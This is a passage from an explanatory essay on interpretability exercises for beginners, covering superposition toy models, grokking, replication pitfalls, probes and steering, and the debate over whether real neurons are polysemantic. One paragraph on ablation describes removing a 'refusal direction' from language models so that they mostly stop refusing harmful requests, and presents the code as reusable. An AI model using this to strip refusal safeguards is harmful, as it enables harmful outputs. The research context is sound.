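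m* ~ E ln(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the formula gives a width of about 265. The trained models had reached full representation by a width of 350, so the formula gives roughly the right threshold.

It may also explain Bal's third regime. With 160 features at 99% sparsity, E is 1.6 and the formula gives a critical width of about 7, well below the 20 dimensions available. At 95% sparsity, E is 8 and the critical width is about 24, slightly more than the 20 available. "Diffuse sharing" appears in the only cell of that column where the formula predicts full representation. The formula is meant for much larger models, so this is only suggestive.

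Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from ignored features, grows in proportion to E and depends little on the width. Well above the critical width, doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling E nearly quadruples it.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. The rarest features were the last to get a column, so the model had to be wider to represent every feature. The loss fell because the frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference.

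### Large models with equal features

When every feature gets a column, theory can describe large models with only a few numbers. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied a version of the model with separate matrices for compressing and reconstructing, whose product W plays the role of WᵀW in the original model. As the number of equal features grew, the diagonal entries of W converged to one value, a, and the biases to another, b. The off-diagonal entries looked like random noise.

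Each output is then

x′ᵢ = ReLU(a(xᵢ + ν) + b)

where ν is the combined interference from all the other features. It is the sum of many small contributions, so it approximately follows a bell curve, and only its spread, σ, matters. The loss therefore depends on a, b and σ. In an example with 512 features, each present 4.5% of the time, a was about 1.29 and b about −0.18. With these values and no interference, a feature below 0.14 comes back as 0, and one with value 1 comes back as 1.11.

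To test whether the individual weights mattered, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand that makes σ as small as possible. Its entries form a pattern like a Persian rug and look nothing like the trained weights, but it had essentially the same loss as the trained weights. They also showed that replacing the ReLU with another function applied to each output separately could improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

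Pentagons and tetrahedra appear when a few features interact in a few dimensions. In a large model with many features present at once, the diagonal, the bias and the spread of the interference are therefore better things for a learner to look for. But the theory assumes that the model treats all features alike, which Guo and colleagues found to be false below the critical width.

### Uneven and correlated features

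When features are unequal, small models distort the regular shapes that their feature directions would otherwise form. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, whose directions formed a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature appeared. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model ignored it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

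Correlation between features also affects how the network arranges them. In one experiment, paired features were always present or absent together, though their values were independent. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, where they can't interfere with each other. With three pairs there wasn't room for that, and the members of each pair ended up next to each other in a hexagon.

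As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another. The features within all three pairs stayed separate when features were present at most 5% of the time, and all three pairs had merged at 25–50%. A merged pair shares one direction that represents the sum of its two features, much as in PCA. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. A learner whose data generator accidentally links features can therefore get clean, repeatable results from a different experiment than the one they intended.

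### Why identical settings give different shapes

As the fifth feature gets rarer, the pentagon and the two opposite pairs follow separate loss curves, which cross where the best shape changes. Training doesn't always end on the lower curve, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change improves even though a larger one would. The starting weights largely determine which arrangement it reaches.

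Elhage and colleagues warn people rebuilding the experiment that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to optimize than models with three. They had to fit each model several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss. Large models have less of this problem. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds, and the differences between seeds were too small to see on their graphs.

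The usual solution is to train many copies at once by adding an axis to the weight array, so that the copies share the code and the computation but have separate weights. If one run finds the best shape 30% of the time, the chance that ten independent copies all miss it is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). The copies should have different starting weights, and the learner should compare their losses on the same large batch of fresh inputs, so that chance variation in the inputs doesn't determine which copy has the lowest loss.

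The lowest-loss copy shows the best arrangement found, but it may not be typical, so it helps to also record how many copies reached each arrangement. Averaging across copies can mislead. If half the copies store a feature with length 1 and half ignore it, the average length is 0.5, which matches none of them. The phase diagram's averages have this problem near the borders.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

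Features can also move through several arrangements during a single training run. One of Elhage and colleagues' models had many equal features, which all ended up in opposite pairs. During training, some of these features jumped from one dimensionality to another. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) explained such jumps for six features in two dimensions. They took sparsity to its limit, where each input has exactly one feature, and derived a formula for the loss. Several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Near a critical point the slopes are tiny, so training slows and the loss curve looks flat until the weights move away and the loss drops.

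| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square, two features ignored | 0.111 |
| Square, one ignored feature's bias set to its mean | 0.104 |
| Pentagon, one feature ignored | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, ignored feature's bias set to its mean | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 |

The values for the squares follow from their formula, and Chen and colleagues list the other three.

Training started from a square with a little random noise, so that runs would pass through high-loss arrangements early. In one sequence, the network moved from a square to a pentagon and then adjusted the ignored feature's bias, and the loss curve had a plateau at each stage. Other sequences ended at a square, sometimes with outputs stuck at zero. In a second experiment, 400 runs from more varied starting points also spent most of their time near the predicted loss levels.

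The hexagon has the lowest loss in the table, but Chen and colleagues never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They did see that change in the Bayesian posterior, which is how probable each setting of the weights is given the training examples. The pentagon was more probable with fewer than about 600 examples, and the hexagon was more probable with more than about 700. Gradient descent can therefore fail to find a better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that their networks don't store six independent features as a hexagon.

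A flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has finished. Comparing the plateau loss with the known loss of each shape is more informative, as long as the data match the assumptions behind the table.

### Neurons that share features by chance

In the cases so far, features shared dimensions because there were more features than dimensions. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights can give two unrelated features their strongest connection to the same neuron, and either regularization or noise can then cause training to strengthen both connections.

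The regularized version uses an autoencoder like the one above, with an L1 penalty on the hidden values. The penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most strongly at initialization. With m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. When they do, their weights have opposite signs half the time. In those cases, the output ReLU removes the interference, and nothing pushes the features apart. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m).

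For 256 features, the estimate is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and 4 even with 4,096. Experiments with these sizes agreed with the estimate. The result may depend on the data, because each input contained only one feature. If two features on the same neuron were sometimes present together, they would partly cancel, and separating them would lower the loss.

A learner who finds a neuron that responds to several features should count the features and neurons before concluding that the model had too few neurons to give each feature its own. Retraining with a different random seed is a useful second test, because features that share a neuron by chance should then be grouped differently.

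### Training on a fixed set of examples

The standard experiment draws fresh inputs at every step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the same kind of model on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 features at 99.9% sparsity, so an average example had ten active features, and they rescaled every example to length 1. Most of their pictures show models with two hidden dimensions.

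With a small training set, the columns of W form a messy cloud that looks like a failed run. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden values of the training examples, the points formed a regular polygon, with one corner for each of the T training examples. The network was storing whole examples in superposition. Training examples are ideal for this because two of them never occur in the same input. These examples also shared almost no features.

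With a large training set, five features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. Between the small-data and large-data regimes, neither pattern is clear, and adding data raises the test loss before lowering it again, an effect called double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged results over four training sets of each size to check that the rise wasn't due to chance. It also appeared in models with more hidden dimensions.

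The independent researcher Adam Jermyn replicated the two-dimensional experiment and found the same three regimes, but with different numbers:

| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Messy regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 |
| Features take over | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Since every example has length 1, a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. At their peak, the original networks had a loss slightly above 1, while Jermyn's had a loss thousands of times higher. Neither side could explain the difference, although Jermyn had followed the published description as closely as possible. In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn also replicated some of the findings and saw double descent with a tenth as many features and lower sparsity. There is therefore good evidence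 that the regimes exist, but a learner shouldn't expect to match the boundaries between them.

Jermyn then found that, across different sparsity levels, features took over once the average feature had appeared in about ten training examples. At 99.9% sparsity, this means about 10,000 examples, between the two values in the table. The rule fitted less well in models with more hidden dimensions.

A network can also store both features and individual examples. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored four ordinary features and that example in place of the fifth.

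### What weight decay does here

In the standard grokking run, the training set is fixed, and weight decay moves the network from memorizing answers to using a general method. Weight decay does not serve this purpose in the usual superposition experiment, which has no fixed training set to memorize. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, and their networks still stored more features than they had dimensions.

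When the training set is fixed, its size affects whether the network learns examples or features more than weight decay does. Jermyn tested whether stronger decay would make the network switch from examples to features at a smaller training set, and the switching point didn't move. Henighan and colleagues did find that decay affects the size of the double descent bump, which is largest when decay is weak.

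Their weight decay was also very mild. They used AdamW with a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that rose to 0.001 and then fell to zero over 50,000 steps. A weight that received no gradient would keep about 78% of its size, whereas in the standard grokking run it would shrink to almost nothing. Using the grokking value of 1 in a superposition model would probably make it drop features that it would otherwise store, because rare features produce few gradients to counteract the decay.

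The delayed improvement in grokking happens over training time with the data held fixed, while in this double descent it appears across finished networks trained on different amounts of data. Bereska and colleagues give one link between the two. The estimated number of features in a grokking network dropped sharply when it generalized. But they found little or no superposition in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, so the memorizing phase of grokking is not simply a larger version of the polygon of examples.

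### Settings and common mistakes

| Setting | Expected result | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sparsity | More features share dimensions | Using the same number of steps at every sparsity |
| Unequal importance | The least important features drop out first | Treating an ignored feature as a bug |
| More hidden dimensions | Partial, then full representation | Reading dimensionality without column lengths |
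| New starting weights | Different shapes in small models | Trusting one run, or averaging different shapes |
| Linked features | Right angles, neighbours or merged pairs | Linking features by accident in the data code |
| Small fixed training set | A polygon of examples | Plotting only the columns of W |
| Weight decay | Superposition forms without it | Copying the value from the grokking recipe |

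## What the exercises teach, and the case against starting with them

The argument for starting with these exercises also depends on whether the skills they teach carry over to larger networks. Some carry over almost unchanged, most clearly ablation.

In the modular-addition network, a learner can remove ten directions from the neurons' values and watch the loss rise to 5.27. To remove one direction r, rescaled to length 1, from a vector h, the learner computes

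h′ = h − (h · r)r

The number h · r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h. Researchers have applied the same formula to language models trained to refuse harmful requests. They averaged the model's running vector over harmful requests, subtracted its average over harmless ones, and used the difference as r. When they removed that direction throughout the network, the models mostly stopped refusing. A learner who has written this line of code for modular addition can reuse both the code and the control, which is to remove a direction that shouldn't matter.

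The other skills transfer less completely:

| Skill | Where the learner practises it | What changes with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing basis | Waves in the embedding, columns of W | Nobody has a list of the right directions |
| Ablation | Key frequencies, single neurons | The learner has to choose the prompts |
| Comparing seeds | Key frequencies, pentagons and pairs | Most published models come from one training run |
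| Training loops | Both networks, from scratch | Most projects start from finished weights |

In modular addition, a learner measures an ablation on all 12,769 questions, so there are no prompts to choose. On a language model, the learner has to choose them, which is harder than it sounds. A common technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Copying from "The Colosseum is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" tests where the model handles the landmark. If the prompts also differ in length or grammar, the result could reflect those differences instead.

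Comparing seeds teaches a learner to ask whether a result was luck, but beginners can rarely do this with large models, which take too much compute to retrain ten times. They can instead vary the prompts and repeat the experiment on other models.

### What the exercises leave out

Neither exercise involves language, so beginners don't encounter a class of mistakes that arise with language models. For example, open language models use special markers to separate the user's text from the model's reply, and the markers differ between models. Using the wrong ones may make the answers only slightly worse, so the code still runs and the errors in the results are easy to miss. Modular addition has exact reference values, such as the starting loss of 4.73, that expose many bugs. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is to check that it reaches its published benchmark scores.

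Learners also don't build a dataset or score free text. The papers supply the question, the method and the expected answer.

Nanda's guide for beginners, which he last updated in September 2025, sorts research skills by how quickly they give feedback. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, days for exploring without getting stuck, weeks for deciding when to drop a project, and months for having good ideas. The two exercises mostly train the skills with the fastest feedback, which Nanda recommends learning first. He also tells beginners to borrow a question from an existing paper instead of waiting until they can think of a good one. But an exercise with a published answer offers little practice in exploring, which he says often takes up more than half of a project.

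None of this shows how much the exercises help in practice. ARENA's impact reports assess the programme as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of two optional exercise sets. No published study seems to compare people who did these exercises with similar people who spent the same days on a language model. Comparing ARENA participants who did the exercises with those who didn't would be misleading, because participants who choose optional exercises are probably more confident or more interested. The fourth premise therefore rests on the overlap between the tasks and on individual accounts such as Balcells's.

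### Nanda's change of advice

In his 2025 guide, Nanda describes interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks as a past fad, and he includes his own grokking work. He writes, "I no longer recommend working on this." His reasons are that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that deeper findings are unlikely to generalize because the models are so artificial.

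This is advice against writing another modular-addition paper in the hope of discovering something new. It doesn't apply to a learner who spends two days on the experiment and moves on, because the learner doesn't need the result to be new.

But the guide's advice about practice has changed too. Nanda still considers it essential to build a transformer from scratch and work through ARENA's introduction to interpretability. After that, he wants beginners to be able to code a few techniques, including activation patching, simple classifiers trained on activations, and using sparse autoencoders, on GPT-2 Small, an old and fairly small language model. He suggests skimming or skipping the first section of ARENA's sparse autoencoder exercises and not worrying about how to train one. Training one is the second of the two parts Kaieda recommended in the superposition set. None of the guide's starter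 projects uses a toy model of either kind.

So the guide leaves little time for the two exercises, though it doesn't warn against them as practice. It allows at most a month for the basics, followed by two to four weeks of small projects lasting one to five days each. Two to four days on toy models would take 10–20% of that first month's working days.

Nanda still recommends replication. The first starter project on his list is to replicate a key result from a paper and then extend it. But he has changed his advice about which kind of network beginners should use.

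Nanda's list of fads also weakens the case for choosing exercises by topic. It includes finding circuits in language models by ablating their components and making small refinements to sparse autoencoders, both of which were popular research on real models. A beginner who practised on those topics two years earlier would also have chosen something he now considers mostly exhausted, but would still have learned to run experiments.

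### Starting with a language model

One of the guide's exercises is small enough to compare directly with the toy models. The learner builds a "happiness" direction for GPT-2 Small:

1. Ask another language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 Small on each prompt and save the running vector from a middle layer.
3. Subtract the average vector for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones.
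4. Add the difference to the running vector while GPT-2 Small writes new text.
5. Have a language model rate how happy the text is, with and without the addition.

This takes less computation than grokking. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, roughly 550 times as many as the modular-addition network, but it is already trained. If the prompts average 20 tokens, running all 64 takes 64 × 20 × 124 million × 2 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than a full grokking run. Writing and rating the new text adds to this, but saving computation is not a reason to prefer modular addition.

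The toy models are easier to check. Two groups of 32 prompts will have different averages even if someone splits the prompts at random. If V is the average squared distance between a prompt's vector and the overall mean, the squared length of the difference between two such averages is about

V/32 + V/32 = V/16

The difference is therefore about a quarter as long as a typical prompt's distance from the mean, even though it represents nothing. A learner should build a direction from a random split, scale it to the same length as the happiness direction, and see whether adding it also changes the ratings. Even if it doesn't, the happiness direction could stand for exclamation marks or holidays if the happy prompts contain more of them. The small autoencoder's columns don't have this ambiguity because the experimenter defined the features.

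Another of Nanda's suggestions is to repeat an experiment on truth. The learner collects true and false statements, runs a model on them, and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the resulting vectors:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the vector for a statement, and w and b are the probe's weights and bias. With vectors of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, such a probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 769 statements, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on 500 training statements is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything general. The learner needs to test it on unseen statements, preferably about a different subject, and to train a second probe on shuffled labels as a control. Someone who has replicated grokking should recognize the problem, having seen a network score 100% on its training questions and close to 0% on the rest.

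The main drawback of these projects is that they have no complete answer. The happiness direction may work without the learner ever finding out how the model uses it. This matters in a first exercise because a beginner who gets a confusing result can't tell whether the model is complicated or the code is wrong.

### Puzzles without a published answer

Some researchers still teach with toy models. *Mech Interp Puzzles*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, is a series of monthly challenges modelled on earlier ones from ARENA. Each puzzle provides a starter notebook and the weights of a small network trained on an algorithmic task, and the learner has to work out the algorithm. The site listed two puzzles before a summer break, one with a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten and one with a network that finds the largest number in a list. The next puzzle was due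 in September 2026.

The lab doesn't argue against Nanda's advice on the site, but the format addresses part of it. Learners have no published graph to aim for and no training run to wait for. They have to form a hypothesis and try to disprove it, which the standard replications leave out.

The counting puzzle has ten billion possible sequences, too many to test one by one. The learner also has to choose a sensible baseline. If the ten symbols are drawn independently and with equal probability, the most common answer is 7, and a network that always gave it would be right about 36% of the time. A learner who instead compared the network with random guessing among ten answers would overrate a score of 40%.

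These puzzles still don't involve language or give the learner practice in choosing a research question. They are probably most useful after one of the standard replications, when the learner has working code for ablations and wants to test whether the skill carries over to an unfamiliar network.

### When the known answer is wrong

Toy models may also teach learners to expect tidy explanations, but a tidy explanation can be false, as it was for a model called "compressed computation".

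The small autoencoder only stores features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented the compressed-computation model as a network that also seemed to compute with more features than it had neurons. It had 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A direct connection carried x to the output, and 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

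The obvious strategy is to give 50 functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is present, it is negative half the time, and ignoring it then causes no error because its ReLU is 0. When it is positive, the mean squared error is 1/3. The average error is therefore 1/6 for an ignored function and 1/12 ≈ 0.083 over all 100 functions. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the functions alike, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

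*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model first turned its 100 inputs into random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions there typically overlap by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, so the direct connection delivered each input with a little of all the others mixed in. The neurons had to correct this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. That is equivalent to training them on the labels

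y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. Nobody had intended to put M in the task.

The researchers then varied M. The network's advantage over the obvious strategy grew with M while M was small, and vanished when they set M to zero. To test whether the mixing only helped training find a clever solution, they trained a network with the mixing, then removed the mixing and kept training. The loss immediately jumped to 0.083 or above. They showed that the network's advantage depends on M, but did not fully work out what the network does with M.

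The mistake mattered because the model was meant to test other interpretability methods against a known answer. Anyone who judged a method by whether it found 100 functions sharing 50 neurons would have been checking it against the wrong answer.

A repair in 2026 removed the direct connection and changed the loss to the fourth power of the error. A network of the same size then learned all 100 functions about equally well, with each function spread over five to seven neurons. The change of loss matters because total squared error can be low even when a few errors are large. Suppose that two functions can have errors of 1 and 0, or of 0.8 each. The first option has the lower total squared error (1 against 1.28), while the second has the lower total when errors are raised to the fourth power (0.82 against 1).

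This episode supports the objection, since experienced researchers had accepted an explanation because it was plausible and the loss was below the baseline. It also supports using toy models, because setting M to zero and retraining takes a few minutes, whereas nobody can remove the interference from a language model and retrain it for comparison. Much of the correction came from people on mentoring programmes for new researchers, so learners can acquire the skills involved.

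It would make a good next exercise. A run of 10,000 steps with 2,048 examples each takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, roughly 500 times fewer than the grokking run. The learner could reproduce the 0.06 and try to explain it before reading the correction. Nanda similarly recommends spending five minutes listing the ways any promising result could be false.

### Do real neurons behave like the toy model?

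A more serious objection is that superposition may describe real networks poorly. The objection gained force in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped propose superposition to explain neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Part of the essay revisits InceptionV1, the image-recognition network behind much of the early evidence. One of its neurons responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like unrelated features packed arbitrarily into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He also retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping the amount of data and the network size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret before, but 99–100% were afterwards.

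He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons.

The standard toy model can't show this, because its features are independent. No broader concept covers features 1 and 2, so a network with too few dimensions can only drop features or let them interfere. The closest match is Elhage and colleagues' variant with correlated features, in which pairs merged into a single direction as the features became more common. That variant suits a learner who wants the exercise to resemble real data, since concepts in real data are seldom independent.

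### How much the neuron counts show

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single function.

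In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a fair comparison, and the two figures do come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

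A sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The change in the test is a bigger problem. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the older count included a neuron only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured over half of the variance in its activations, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons met that standard. Having one main meaning is an easier standard, because a neuron can have an obvious meaning even when its exact activations are hard to predict.

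Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures prediction more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a separate AI model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. The researchers also set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run, and the language-model loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

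The second result doesn't mean a person could read the remaining neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. This tests only how many neurons matter, not the 90% estimate.

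Working at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at outputs instead in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. An active neuron adds a scaled copy of one fixed direction to the model's running vector, so a neuron that stood for two unrelated concepts would add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also show why studying only the inputs can mislead. One neuron in a Llama model was active on two prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases. A beginner who grouped its inputs by subject would have missed this connection and counted the neuron as evidence for superposition.

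### What defenders of superposition can answer

These studies examine neurons, but the pentagon model's hidden layer has no neurons, only two arbitrary coordinates. The closest equivalent to that layer in a transformer is the residual stream, the running vector that passes between layers. The October and November results apply more directly to the less familiar version of the toy model, which has a ReLU in the hidden layer.

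Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes the same distinction, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model working near its capacity. One reason is that the residual stream needs more compression. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all write to the same vector of 1,600 numbers, or 192 neurons per dimension. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. But Linsefors also doubts that the concept has much practical use, so this is only a partial defence of teaching it.

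In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda calls the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He says it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can do something different in combination.

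Findings from the small autoencoder hold for that model, whatever researchers conclude about language models, so a learner can still use it to understand why interference depends on sparsity. It would be a mistake to assume that a confusing neuron in a real model must be explained by superposition, and to train a sparse autoencoder before looking at what the neuron adds to the output.

### When an AI system can do the exercise

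AI coding agents can write both replications from a short request, and both experiments have public code for them to draw on. A finished notebook is therefore weak evidence of its author's ability. It is also easy to complete the exercises without learning anything, since an assistant is likely to mention that the grokking network uses sines and cosines before the learner has looked at any weights.

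Nanda's advice on using AI to write code depends on the purpose of the code. For research, he considers AI help essential. For exercises such as ARENA's, he recommends using a chatbot only as a tutor, in a separate browser window, without copying and pasting code. He also suggests rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing them if an AI system wrote most of the original code. He gave this advice in September 2025 and expected the details to become outdated quickly.

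A randomised trial supports the distinction. In work published by Anthropic in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to score better than people who handed over the work, but they chose their own approach, so the difference could come from existing differences between the people.

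The trial measured knowledge of one library immediately after a short session. It didn't involve interpretability or test later recall. Still, debugging is one of the main skills these replications are supposed to teach, and learners don't practice it when an assistant supplies working code.

A reasonable division is for the learner to write the network, loss and ablations, and leave plotting and file handling to the assistant. Writing down a prediction before each run also helps, such as the sparsity at which the second feature will appear or how removing the key frequencies will change the loss. An assistant can calculate these too, but when the learner's own prediction is wrong, it shows them what they haven't understood.
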